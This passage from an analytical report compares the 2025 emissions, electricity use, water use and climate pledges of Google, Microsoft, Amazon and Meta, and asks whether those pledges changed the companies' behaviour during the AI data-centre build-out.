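| Electricity used (TWh) | 43.6 | 37.0 | not given | about 25 |
| Growth in electricity use | 37% | 24% | not given | 35% |
| Scope 2, market-based | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | near zero in 2024 |
| Scope 2, location-based | 15.1 | 12.0 | not given | about 8.2 |
| Scope 3 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 61.7 | about 11.8 |
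| Total, market-based | 18.8 | 21.1 | 80.9 | 11.9 |
| Total, location-based | 31.2 | 30.4 | not given | 21.7 |
| Headline growth in emissions | 18% | 25% | 16% | 45% |

Amazon's carbon table omits its electricity use and location-based emissions. Meta's approximate figures apply the 2025 growth rates to the 2024 amounts in its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) and *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025). The location-based totals for Google and Microsoft use the location-based figure for Scope 2 and keep Scope 3 as reported.

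The headline growth rates in the last row are not strictly comparable. Google's covers only the emissions that count toward its target, about 14.5 million of 18.8 million tonnes. Microsoft's uses the company's own criteria, which give 20.3 million tonnes instead of 21.1 million, and its reporting year ended six months before the others'. Most of Amazon's emissions come from shopping and deliveries. None of the four companies reports AI's emissions separately from those of its other work.

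News stories often mix these measures. *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) swaps the two companies' growth rates, reporting 16% for Google and 18% for Amazon. It also pairs Google's full inventory of 18.8 million tonnes with a rise since 2019 that was calculated from the smaller total.

Outside accountants reviewed many of the annual figures but gave only limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full audit. Ernst & Young's review leaves out Alphabet's progress toward its goals, and Deloitte's review of Microsoft covers only the latest year, so neither firm vouches for the trends that matter most here.

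### Google

Google's main target is to halve its combined emissions from 2019 levels by 2030, as part of a plan to reach net zero that year. The target covers Scope 1, market-based Scope 2 and most of Scope 3. In 2020 Google also set a goal of running on carbon-free electricity every hour of the day by 2030, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026).

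Emissions within the target rose by 18% in 2025, to 81% above the baseline, as ESG Dive reports. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts Scope 3 within the target at 11.6 million tonnes, which implies a total of about 14.5 million and a 2019 baseline of about 8 million. To reach 4 million by 2030, Google would have to cut its emissions by 72% in five years, or by about 23% every year. (New Project Media puts the growth in electricity use at 39%, while ESG Dive and other outlets give 37%.)

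The target leaves out about 4.3 million tonnes of Alphabet's Scope 3 emissions. ESG Dive reports that Google excludes some food and other purchases that it considers peripheral or has little power to influence. Google also subtracts certificates that cover part of its suppliers' electricity. It is reasonable to limit a target to emissions the company can influence, but the target figure omits nearly a quarter of the full inventory.

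Google has made the most progress on electricity. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 3% while its electricity use grew by 37%. Dividing emissions by electricity use gives about 65 grams per kWh, down from the 94 grams that Elsworth and colleagues used for 2024. The location-based figure is about 347 grams, almost the same as the 345 they used. The improvement therefore came from Google's clean-energy purchases, since the grids that supply its data centres became no cleaner.

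Part of the fall may also reflect Google's purchase of hourly certificates, which Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports it began using in 2025 to support its claims. Carbon-free power supplied about 65% of Google's electricity by the hourly measure, down from 66% the year before, and 100% by the annual measure. Google needed a lot of new clean power to hold the hourly share steady while demand grew so fast, but it has four years left to cover the remaining 35%.

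The gap is widest in Asia. S&P Global (2026) puts the hourly carbon-free share there at 13% and points to scarce land for solar and wind farms in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan. Ernst & Young's regional figures show how this affects the accounts:

| Alphabet's Scope 2 emissions, 2025 | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Removed by contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 93% |
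| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 89% |
| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16% |

Alphabet can claim 100% renewable electricity and still report 2.8 million tonnes of emissions from electricity because it calculates the percentage worldwide but the emissions by region. In the worldwide percentage, a surplus in one region can make up for a shortage in another, but wind farms in Texas do little to lower the emissions reported for Asia.

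Critics think Google's emphasis on market-based figures is misleading. In 2025 Ressel, of the advocacy group Kairos Fellowship, told Computer Weekly that the company used clean power bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". That overstates the case against the accounts, because Alphabet publishes both market-based and location-based figures. It is a fairer criticism of the headline figures, since the location-based figure is more than five times as high and has no target.

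Google attributes the rise in Scope 3 mainly to making and transporting hardware and building data centres. Kate Brandt, its chief sustainability officer, said that its AI infrastructure was growing faster than the grid was becoming cleaner. Google also estimates that its emissions, 14.5 million tonnes, would have been five times as high without its efforts. Its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) expresses the same claim as more than 58 million tonnes of avoided emissions, about four times what it emitted.

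That estimate compares Google's emissions with what they would have been if the company had taken no action. According to the footnotes, the avoided emissions include reductions from normal operations, such as more efficient hardware and software. Google had strong commercial reasons to make those improvements anyway, so the 58 million tonnes do not measure the effect of its climate pledge.

Google is keeping its 2030 goals but admits that reaching them "is getting harder". In 2030 it will start counting credits for removing carbon and destroying other potent greenhouse gases. It has contracted for about 2.4 million tonnes of these credits in total, less than a fifth of its emissions in one year.

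### Microsoft

In 2020 Microsoft promised to become carbon negative by 2030. By its own criteria, it emitted 12.9 million tonnes in its 2020 financial year and 20.3 million in 2025, an increase of 58%. Its electricity use grew to 3.4 times its earlier level.

Much of the 25% jump in the latest year comes from Microsoft's decision to stop buying unbundled certificates from existing wind and solar farms. Until February 2025, these certificates covered part of its electricity use. Without them, its market-based Scope 2 emissions rose tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes. This rise accounts for 60% of the increase in Microsoft's total emissions, which would otherwise have grown by 10%.

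| Microsoft's emissions (million tonnes) | 2024 financial year | 2025 financial year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 2, market-based | 0.26 | 2.71 | +945% |
| Scope 2, location-based | 9.96 | 12.03 | +21% |
| Total, market-based, own criteria | 16.2 | 20.3 | +25% |
| Total, market-based, GHG Protocol | 16.7 | 21.1 | +27% |
| Total, location-based | 26.4 | 30.4 | +15% |

The location-based total is a better guide to the trend, because it doesn't depend on whether Microsoft buys certificates. It grew by 15% in the latest year and has grown by 80% since 2020. By this measure, Microsoft's emissions rose less than its headline figure suggests in the year it stopped buying certificates, but more than its headline figures suggested over the full five years.

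Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes the certificates as "non-additional" and says the company would rather spend the money on adding new clean power to the grid. Research on certificates supports that reasoning. The certificates probably did little for the climate, and Microsoft stopped buying them even though this made its reported figure worse, so it was not concerned only with that figure.

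Microsoft still says it matched 100% of its annual electricity use with renewable energy. Its data sheet lists contracts for 34.5 TWh, or 93% of the 37.0 TWh it used. It reaches 100% by also counting the wind, solar and hydropower already in the mix of the grids it uses. As at Google, the remaining emissions are concentrated in Asia, which accounts for three-quarters of Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 total. In North America, contracts reduce the Scope 2 figure from 6.3 million tonnes to about 1,200 tonnes.

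Microsoft also publishes an estimate of what it would have emitted without four kinds of measures, including clean electricity and more efficient Xbox consoles. For 2025 the estimate is 34 million tonnes, 14 million more than it reported. The difference between its location-based and market-based Scope 2 figures is 9.3 million tonnes, so about two-thirds of the claimed reduction could come from clean power contracts. Those contracts reduced emissions only to the extent that they caused new clean generation.

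Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Melanie Nakagawa, its chief sustainability officer, write that sustainability solutions are not growing fast enough to meet demand from AI, but insist that they are not lowering their ambition. However, Day (2026), in *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*, reports that executives considered shelving a target to match the company's electricity use with renewables every hour, and that the company told partners it would pull back from new carbon removal deals.

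Carbon removal matters more to Microsoft than to the other companies, because Microsoft can't become carbon negative without it. The projects it added in 2025 should remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, or about 1.5 million a year on average. Earlier contracts will add to this, but to become carbon negative at its present level of emissions, Microsoft would need to remove more than 20 million tonnes every year.

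### Amazon

Amazon co-founded the Climate Pledge in 2019, promising net-zero emissions by 2040, the latest deadline of the four. That year it also set a goal of matching all its electricity with renewable energy by 2030, which it later brought forward to 2025. Amazon announced that it had met this goal seven years ahead of the original date.

Amazon's emissions rose by 16% in 2025, to 80.9 million tonnes. Scope 3 emissions accounted for 90% of the increase. Measured with market-based accounting, emissions from purchased electricity grew faster, by 34%, but made up only 5% of the total. Emissions per dollar of revenue rose by 3%, the first increase since Amazon began tracking its carbon intensity in 2019 (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*).

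Amazon says it always expected emissions to rise before they fell. Its sustainability report lists investments in 42 gigawatts of carbon-free capacity, some of it still unbuilt, and 52,700 electric delivery vans. The report also cites research that found moving a company's work into Amazon's data centres makes the processing about four times as efficient. Kara Hurst, the chief sustainability officer, told McDonnell that the footprint would keep rising for years because of data centre construction. This forecast is candid and consistent with a 2040 deadline, but it means nobody can check for a long time whether Amazon is on course to meet its pledge.

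In November 2026 Amazon added a nearer goal of cutting the carbon emitted per unit of electricity by 65% from 2019 levels by 2030 (*Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*, Hurst, 2026). The goal applies to all of Amazon's operations, although *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) links it to rising demand from data centres.

Hurst calls the goal "science-aligned". Whether a path for carbon per kWh is safe for the world depends on how much electricity the world uses. A company whose use grows much faster than everyone else's can follow that path and still produce a growing share of the remaining emissions. If Amazon's electricity use in 2030 were 5.7 times as high as in 2019, it could meet the goal while emitting twice as much from electricity as it did in 2019.

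The goal may also require no further improvement. Joshi (2026), in *How Amazon’s new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy*, argues that Amazon seems to have achieved it five years ago. Amazon's published figures allow a partial check, if the goal uses market-based accounting:

| Year | Scope 2 emissions (million tonnes) | Change since 2019 | Growth in electricity use needed to have met the goal |
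|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.50 | | |
| 2021 | 4.07 | −26% | 2.1 times the 2019 level |
| 2025 | 3.74 | −32% | 1.9 times the 2019 level |

For Joshi's date to be right, Amazon's electricity use must have more than doubled in two years, which these figures can't confirm. To meet the goal by 2025, Amazon needed its use to have almost doubled in six years. Google's use grew about 3.5-fold over those six years, so Amazon had very probably met its 2030 goal before announcing it. If so, its emissions per kWh could rise from now on without breaking the promise. The goal would be much more demanding if Amazon instead measures it with grid averages or hourly matching.

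Outside estimates of Amazon's electricity use differ widely, and the company could settle the question by publishing the figure. Sharecast News (2026) reports that Amazon's data centres used 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, at 0.12 litres per kWh. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 79 TWh, almost as much as Google and Microsoft combined. The IEA's total of 110 TWh for the four companies in 2024 leaves only about 30 TWh for Amazon. The two water figures may cover different sites, and Amazon grew between 2024 and 2025, but growth alone can't explain the gap.

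### Meta

Meta is the only one of the four to say openly that it may move its main deadline. It announced in 2020 that it would reach net zero across its value chain in 2030. Its website also promises to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% from 2021 levels and to keep Scope 3 from exceeding its 2021 level, both by the end of 2031. (Clancy gives 2030 for these two goals.)

Meta's market-based emissions rose by 45% in 2025, to 11.9 million tonnes, and its location-based emissions were 21.7 million tonnes. Its Scope 3 emissions were more than 105% above their 2021 level, so Meta would have to halve them in six years to meet that goal.

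Clancy writes that Meta is far behind on all its pledges, but also reports that its operational emissions have fallen steadily since 2021. The operational goal looks easy to meet if Meta uses market-based accounting. Under that method, contracts reduced its 2024 Scope 2 emissions from 6 million tonnes to 1,358 tonnes, and Scope 1 added only 47,000 tonnes. Together these made up about 0.6% of Meta's market-based total that year, so cutting them by 42% would make almost no difference to the total.

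On 19 November 2026 two Meta executives, Rachel Peterson and Blair Swedeen, wrote that the company was "re-evaluating" its timelines, including the 2030 date for net zero. Meta had expected steady growth and cheaper clean energy when it set the goal, but AI grew much faster than planned. New clean power plants have also had to wait for permits and grid connections, and low-carbon building materials have been slow to reach the market. Meta has not said when it will decide, and its website still lists the 2030 goal.

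These obstacles are real. Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* that Meta has contracted more than 30 gigawatts of clean power, of which less than half is generating electricity. S&P Global (2026) finds a similar delay at Microsoft, where about half the contracted capacity is still at the planning stage. But the fast growth that Peterson and Swedeen describe results largely from Meta's decision to build so much so quickly. Meta could have treated its climate goal as binding and built only as fast as clean power and materials became available.

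### Chips, servers and buildings

Spending on new equipment and buildings explains much of the growth at all four companies. The GHG Protocol calls these purchases "capital goods" and puts the emissions from making them in Scope 3:

| | Emissions from capital goods (million tonnes) | Change in the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 17.0 | +43% |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | +44% |
| Google | up to 9.0 | not given |
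| Meta | not given | +58% |

Capital goods accounted for 45% of the total increase in Amazon's emissions. At Microsoft, emissions from capital goods grew by 2.8 million tonnes, more than Scope 3 emissions as a whole, because emissions from other sources, such as the use of its devices, fell. Alphabet combines its capital goods figure with emissions from customers' use of its products, citing business confidentiality, though it describes the emissions from product use as immaterial.

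Companies count all of a server's manufacturing emissions in the year they buy it, so these emissions rise and fall with purchases. If making each server emits 5 tonnes, a company that buys 100,000 one year and 150,000 the next reports 500,000 tonnes and then 750,000. If it keeps buying 150,000 a year, the figure stops rising, even though its fleet and electricity use may keep growing. A jump in capital goods emissions is an early sign of higher electricity use, because much of the equipment will run for years.

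Companies also have less control over these emissions than over those from their own electricity. They can sign a contract with a solar farm near a data centre, but a chip factory in Asia buys its own power, and making cement releases carbon dioxide whatever energy the kiln uses. Amazon asks its largest suppliers to adopt plans for cutting emissions, and 62% of them had credible plans by the end of 2025. That year it used lower-carbon steel in 33 data centres and lower-carbon concrete in 39. Amazon estimates that lower-carbon materials in 61 building projects avoided 195,000 tonnes of emissions, but its capital goods emissions rose by 5.1 million tonnes, about 26 times as much.

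Scope 3 figures are also much less certain than electricity figures. According to Ernst & Young's report, data from suppliers and other partners supports only about 7% of Alphabet's capital goods emissions. For its most important hardware, the company models the emissions from each component. For some other purchases, it multiplies the amount it spends by an average emissions factor. With that method, a 20% rise in the price of a part increases its reported emissions by 20%, even if the way it is made hasn't changed, unless the company adjusts for the higher price. Alphabet does adjust for general inflation, but the prices of scarce AI equipment can rise much faster than other prices. These percentages are therefore imprecise, though the growth in emissions from construction is too large to be only an accounting effect.

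### Water

The companies' water goals are mostly promises to put water back. A company pays for projects such as restoring wetlands or repairing leaky pipes, estimates how much water the projects add or save, and compares that amount with its own use.

| | Water use in the latest year | Change | Goal for replenishment | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 41 billion litres consumed | +34% | 120% of fresh water consumed, by 2030 | 78% |
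| Microsoft | 8.2 billion litres consumed | +22% | More than it withdraws, by 2030 | 14 billion litres, against 13.3 billion withdrawn |
| Amazon, data centres only | 9.5 billion litres used | −2% | More than its data centres use, by 2030 | 75% |
| Meta | not given | −4% | 200% of consumption in regions of high water stress, 100% in regions of medium stress | not given |

Google's water consumption is the highest and is growing fastest, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google replenished 7.7 billion gallons (29 billion litres) in 2025 but needed about 45 billion litres to reach its 120% goal. As with emissions, growth in consumption makes the goal harder to reach. If consumption rose by another 34%, Google would have to replenish a third more water just to stay at 78%.

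Amazon reduced its water use slightly while its data centres expanded. It cools them with outside air for most of the year and uses water only on the hottest days. It uses 0.12 litres per kWh, far below the 0.84 it cites as the industry average. This is an achievement, though hot days are also when local water supplies are under most strain.

In its 2025 financial year, Microsoft for the first time replenished more water than it withdrew. But 48% of the water it consumed was in areas of high water stress. Smith and Nakagawa acknowledge that replenishing global volumes "is not enough" and write that the company will focus more on the river basins where it operates.

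Meta's direct water consumption fell by 4%, but its consumption in highly water-stressed regions rose by 24%, so the total alone can mislead. Harder reports that Meta is the only large technology company to disclose the water used to generate its electricity, and that this water use rose by 37% before Meta counted its clean power purchases. De Vries-Gao has praised Meta for publishing this figure, which makes its record look worse than those of companies that leave it out.

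### OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

The companies that develop the best-known models don't necessarily own the data centres that run them. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers for its AI infrastructure. When a laboratory rents computing, the cloud company normally counts the emissions from the electricity in its own Scope 2, and the laboratory would count them in Scope 3 as a purchased service. A laboratory that rents 100 megawatts all year causes about 300,000 tonnes of emissions at the American grid average. The cloud company's location-based total includes those tonnes, but none of the four companies breaks down its emissions by customer.

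A cloud company's pledge therefore covers some of a laboratory's emissions without committing the laboratory to anything. The laboratory still decides how large a model to train, how long the model's answers are and which model users get by default. If those choices double the electricity the laboratory needs, the cloud company has to find more clean power or report higher emissions.

The laboratories have disclosed little about their energy use. Altman gave averages for a ChatGPT query without explaining them, and Hausfather could find no figures from Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Even a well-documented figure per query could not replace an annual inventory, because it leaves out how many queries a company handles and how much energy it uses for training.

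SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, differs because it runs its own very large data centres. Gas turbines like those at its Memphis site burn fuel on site, so their emissions count as Scope 1 for whichever company operates them, and renewable energy certificates cannot reduce that figure. To compare SpaceX with Google or Meta, outsiders would need its annual fuel and electricity use, its emissions in each scope, and a baseline year.

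## Have the promises changed what companies do?

A climate promise makes a difference only if a company acts differently because of it. A company that cuts the energy per answer also saves chip time, for example, so it would probably do so without any climate goal. The effect of a promise is therefore:

Effect = what the company did − what it would have done without the promise

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its pledge, but similar companies that made no pledge can provide an estimate. Suppose data centre operators that sign a pledge lower their average PUE from 1.60 to 1.40, while similar operators that don't sign go from 1.60 to 1.45. The pledge then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 improvement, or a quarter. This may overstate the pledge's effect, because operators that already plan to upgrade their cooling are more likely to sign.

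This comparison isn't possible for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, because all four made climate promises in 2019 or 2020. The most useful evidence about them comes from decisions where keeping the promise required extra money or time.

### Clean power contracts

In 2025 Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of clean energy. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, compares the expected output to Greece's annual electricity use, about 48 TWh, which is slightly more than Google used in 2025. Meta has contracted for over 30 gigawatts, though less than half of that is generating power. By February 2026 the four companies had contracted for about 135 gigawatts in total, according to S&P Global.

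The companies had commercial reasons to buy much of this power. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) points out that they are scrambling for all the energy they can find, and that clean energy "ultimately makes business sense". Developers can build solar farms fairly quickly, and the cost of solar power doesn't rise with the price of gas. A company with no climate goal would have signed some of the same contracts.

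However, a shortage of electricity can't explain all of the companies' power purchase agreements. Many give the buyer certificates and some protection against price changes, but no electricity for its data centres. A company that only wanted to run more chips would have little reason to sign an agreement like this, especially for a plant on a distant grid.

Other corporate buyers provide a rough comparison. Companies worldwide contracted for 55.9 gigawatts of clean power in 2025, down from a record 62 gigawatts, according to BloombergNEF research reported by Utility Dive. The number of corporate buyers in the United States fell by 51%, to 33, as project costs and policy uncertainty rose. ESG Today's *Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft Account for Half of Global Clean Energy Purchase Deals in 2025* puts the four companies' share of the worldwide total at 49%.

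Many of the companies that pulled back probably had climate goals too, which suggests a goal is a weak motive once clean power becomes harder to buy. The four technology companies kept buying under the same conditions, but they had fast-growing demand and far more money. Their promises probably led them to buy more clean power than they otherwise would have, though the market data can't show how much more.

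### Testing Google's "five times larger"

Google says its 2025 footprint of about 14.5 million tonnes "would've been five times larger" without its efforts, a claimed saving of about 58 million tonnes. That total includes savings from normal operations. Google's other published figures allow a rough test of how much of the total its climate promises could explain.

Clean power contracts account for about 12 million tonnes, the difference between Google's location-based and market-based emissions from electricity. Efficient cooling and power supply account for about 6 million more. Google's data centres used 42 TWh at a PUE of 1.09, and would have needed another 17 TWh at 1.54, the industry average Brandt cites. The remaining 40 million tonnes or so must come mostly from better chips and software.

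At the average carbon intensity of Google's grids, 40 million tonnes corresponds to about 115 TWh of electricity. Without the savings, Google would have used around 175 TWh, more than a third of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because part of the 40 million tonnes may come from chips that Google didn't have to make, and Google may have used different emission factors. But no company would pay for that much extra electricity and hardware to deliver the same services; it would have improved its software or offered less.

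Only the clean power contracts could plausibly depend on the promise to a large extent:

| Share of the contracts' 12.3 million tonnes due to the promise | Footprint without the promise (million tonnes) | Compared with the actual footprint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | the same |
| Half | 20.7 | 1.4 times |
| All | 26.8 | 1.8 times |

Based on these figures, Google's reported footprint would have been at most about twice as large without its promise. The effect on the atmosphere could be smaller, because developers might have built the same plants for other customers.

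### Purchases that cost and competition can't explain

Carbon removal credits have almost no use beyond meeting a climate goal. A data centre runs just as well without them, and few customers would notice if a company stopped buying them. Microsoft's purchases of removals therefore pass the test more clearly than its purchases of electricity. Amazon's use of lower-carbon steel and concrete may also pass, if these materials cost more than ordinary ones. This kind of spending is also the easiest to cut. Day reports that Microsoft has told partners it will pull back from new removal deals.

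The promises may well have also led companies to support new energy technologies early. In May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, Google announced that it would finance a pilot plant in Nevada by Fervo Energy, which drills into hot rock to generate power around the clock. Google had set its goal of running on carbon-free power every hour only the year before, and the AI power shortage had not yet begun, so the goal is a likely reason for the deal.

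The pilot began operating in 2023. In 2024 Google proposed that the utility NV Energy buy 115 megawatts from a larger Fervo plant and resell it to Google, and Nevada's regulators approved this in 2025. That December Google joined Fervo's $462 million funding round, mainly for a 500-megawatt plant in Utah. If the technology becomes cheap, other companies and countries can use it, which could avoid far more emissions than Google avoids at its own sites.

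Google's later deals are harder to interpret. It has agreed to buy power from 500 megawatts of small nuclear reactors, due between 2030 and 2035, and 200 megawatts from a planned fusion plant. These are risky technologies that need early customers, but by the time Google signed, it also badly needed electricity around the clock. Its contract for 670 megawatts from two Pennsylvania dams, which have operated for decades, does much less to support new technology.

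So a promise can be valuable even if the company misses its target. A company that spends $100 million on a new kind of power plant and fails to halve its emissions may do more good than one that meets an easier target with certificates from old wind farms. But the benefit depends on whether the technology succeeds, and a company can always say that its contribution will come later.

### Gas plants for data centres

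Meta's plans in Louisiana are an example of a climate goal conflicting with speed. In August 2025 the state's regulators approved three gas plants, totalling 2,262 megawatts, to supply Meta's Hyperion data centre. The utility, Entergy, chose to build the plants itself because they were needed quickly, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Seven months later, Meta agreed to pay for seven more plants (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*).

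The ten plants could generate about 7.5 gigawatts, more than six times the peak demand of New Orleans, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Louisiana Regulators Fast-Track Proposal Tripling Number of Gas Plants* (2026). The seven new ones account for 5.2 gigawatts and would cost $12.9 billion. Entergy has signed a 20-year agreement for gas deliveries, according to Singerman's *Data centers' AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans* (2026). The plants would therefore probably still be burning gas in the 2040s, long after Meta's original 2030 date for net zero.

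If the seven plants ran at 60% of capacity, they would generate about 27 TWh a year, slightly more than all the electricity Meta used in 2025. At 400 grams per kWh, they would emit about 11 million tonnes, almost as much as Meta's market-based footprint that year. Meta could still report almost none of these emissions under market-based accounting if it bought certificates for the 27 TWh, which would cost about $55 million a year at an illustrative price of $2 each.

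Harder lists other gas projects for Meta, including an approved 200-megawatt plant in Ohio and a 521-megawatt project under construction in Utah. The company is also looking for ways to offset some of the methane that leaks from gas production by paying for cleaner production elsewhere. That suggests its climate goals still have some influence on how it uses gas but have not stopped it from choosing gas.

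Outsiders have struggled to find out whether Meta needs this much gas. In July 2026 a judge at the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered Meta to provide evidence of how much electricity its data centre would use. Entergy and the commission's own staff had opposed the request for this evidence (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2026). The commissioners overruled the judge by three votes to one (McEwen, 2026).

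The commission is due to vote on the seven plants on 16 December 2026. Local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas plants*).

Other developers plan to burn gas at their data centres rather than wait for a grid connection. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects, so many may never operate. Most data centre operators still prefer to connect to the grid.

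On-site gas is expensive. The IEA calculates that developers need to build 30% to 70% more capacity than they expect to use, because the data centre can't rely on the grid if a turbine breaks down. Companies that plan such sites are willing to pay a large premium to start sooner. If their climate goals mattered as much to them as speed, they could pay a similar premium for clean power or wait until it was available.

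The promises may have an effect despite the gas plants. Without a climate goal, Meta might have built just as many gas plants and bought less solar power. If all 30 gigawatts of its clean power contracts lead to working plants, those plants would generate about 66 TWh a year even at a quarter of capacity, more than twice the seven gas plants' likely output. The promises seem to influence what else a company buys, but they haven't set a limit on how fast it grows.

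### Industry pledges on efficiency

Europe's Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact offers the best chance to compare companies that signed a pledge with companies that didn't. More than a hundred data centre operators have joined since 2021. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), a trade group that helped create the pact, sets out the terms in *Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact*. From January 2025, members' new data centres must have a PUE of no more than 1.3 at full capacity in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones. Members also have goals for clean electricity, water and reuse of equipment.

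Until 2025, members of the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact had to audit their own compliance. Digitalisation World's *Aruba adheres to Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact* says independent firms could carry out the audits using a framework the pact had shared with the European Commission. Digitalisation World's *CNDCP announces first certifications of adherence* quotes the pact's chair, Matt Pullen, as saying that an "extremely high proportion" of signatories received certificates in the first round. Two operators had not yet said they had started the process.

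A high pass rate could mean that the pact made operators improve, or that they could already meet its targets. A PUE target of 1.3 is easy for a company like Google, which averages 1.09, but may be much harder for a small operator. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* finds that many European sites still have a PUE above 1.3 to 1.4, partly because of old buildings and warm weather. This finding doesn't separate the pact's members from other operators, and the 2025 target applies only to new sites.

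The trade association's own survey is more encouraging, though also inconclusive. EUDCA (2026) reports that most operators feel confident of meeting the pact's targets for efficiency, clean power and water, and only a small minority expect to struggle with the PUE limit for new sites. But these are expectations from companies with an interest in appearing successful, and the survey doesn't show what they would have built without the pact.

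No published study appears to have compared members with similar non-members. European rules now require operators to submit energy data, which could help researchers make this comparison. But the data start in 2023, two years after the pact began, so they can't show whether members were already more efficient when they joined. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing operators that joined later with those that never joined, using new sites of similar size and climate.

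There is even less to test in the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched with two United Nations agencies at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members agreed to work together on measurement, standards and research, but companies could join without committing to a numerical limit on their energy use. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, mention the coalition as a forum that could broaden discussion to the environmental harm AI does when, for example, oil companies use it. There appears to be no public record of what each member has delivered, so it would be guesswork to claim that the coalition has changed companies' behaviour.

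### Cleaner hours, carbon fees and smaller models

Google provides some of the best evidence on moving work to cleaner hours. In 2021 Ana Radovanović and colleagues at the company described a system that delays flexible jobs, such as processing videos, when the local grid is expected to be dirtiest. In tests at Google's data centres, it cut power use during those hours by about 1% to 2%. The system was also designed to reduce the cost of power infrastructure, so even this modest change had a commercial benefit.

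No company has published a comparable test of its current AI services, which run on chips that are more expensive to leave idle. A useful test would switch the system on and off on randomly chosen days and record both the change in total emissions and the power used in the dirtiest hours.

Some companies try to influence such decisions with an internal carbon fee. Microsoft has charged its divisions for their emissions since 2012 and uses the money for climate projects. The fee's effect depends on which emissions it covers. A data centre that uses 1 TWh a year at the American average of 341 grams per kWh causes 341,000 tonnes of location-based emissions. A fee of $100 per tonne on these emissions would cost it about $34 million a year. If the fee covers market-based emissions instead and clean power contracts match all the electricity, the data centre pays nothing, and its managers have no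 extra reason to use less.

An internal fee also moves money within a company without necessarily reducing its profits, though it can fund projects that would otherwise have no budget, such as carbon removal. To measure the fee's effect on energy use, a company would need to raise it for some divisions and not others. None of the four companies has published results from such an experiment.

Choosing a smaller model can save much more energy than either measure, but companies already do this to save money. The effect of a climate promise would be clearer if a company chose a smaller model even though it would lose customers, or limited how much people could use a large one. Kunkel and colleagues think individual companies are unlikely to limit the number of prompts voluntarily, since a competitor could offer more.

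Customers could make this choice themselves if they knew how much energy each model used. Developers could publish comparisons at little cost, but none had done so by the end of September 2026, according to Heatmap. The lack of comparisons is better evidence of developers' priorities than another announcement of a more efficient model, because competition already gives them a reason to make models efficient but no reason to disclose which of their products use the most energy.

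### What companies that use AI do

Most companies buy AI services instead of building models, and their choices affect how much electricity those services use. For *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues interviewed 11 people at 10 organisations in the Netherlands, including banks, consultancies, manufacturers, a charity and three very small AI firms. Nine named efficiency, meaning saving time and money, as a main reason for adopting AI. All knew that AI harms the environment, but this had little influence on whether they adopted it.

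Only one participant, who led sustainable IT at a bank, said his company monitored AI's carbon footprint. Four others tracked tokens, mostly to control costs or measure use, and could have estimated emissions from these numbers but did not. Six participants, including the one at the bank, reported no action to reduce the impact. He said the bank's AI board had judged the environmental impact to be very small, but he disagreed.

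| What the 11 participants reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Efficiency as a main reason for adopting AI | 9 |
| Monitoring the environmental impact | 1 |
| Tracking tokens without calculating the impact | 4 |
| No action to reduce the impact | 6 |
| Avoiding AI where another tool would do | 3 |
| Avoiding unnecessarily large models | 2 |

Other participants mentioned caching, reusing existing tools, writing better prompts and choosing a cleaner location. Most of these measures also reduce costs, so even the few companies that acted may have had commercial reasons. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for small and medium-sized firms, also presents Green AI as a means to "resource-efficient and economically viable AI". That is a sensible way to persuade a company, but it makes it harder to tell whether environmental concern changed what the company did.

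The interviews also help explain why companies did so little. Five participants complained that large AI providers don't disclose enough or take enough responsibility. One had no budget for reducing environmental impact, and another described a gap between IT staff, who didn't know what to do, and sustainability staff, who didn't know how to put their ideas into practice. Several said they would address the impact after they had a working product. By then, a company may have built its software around a large model and find it expensive to switch.

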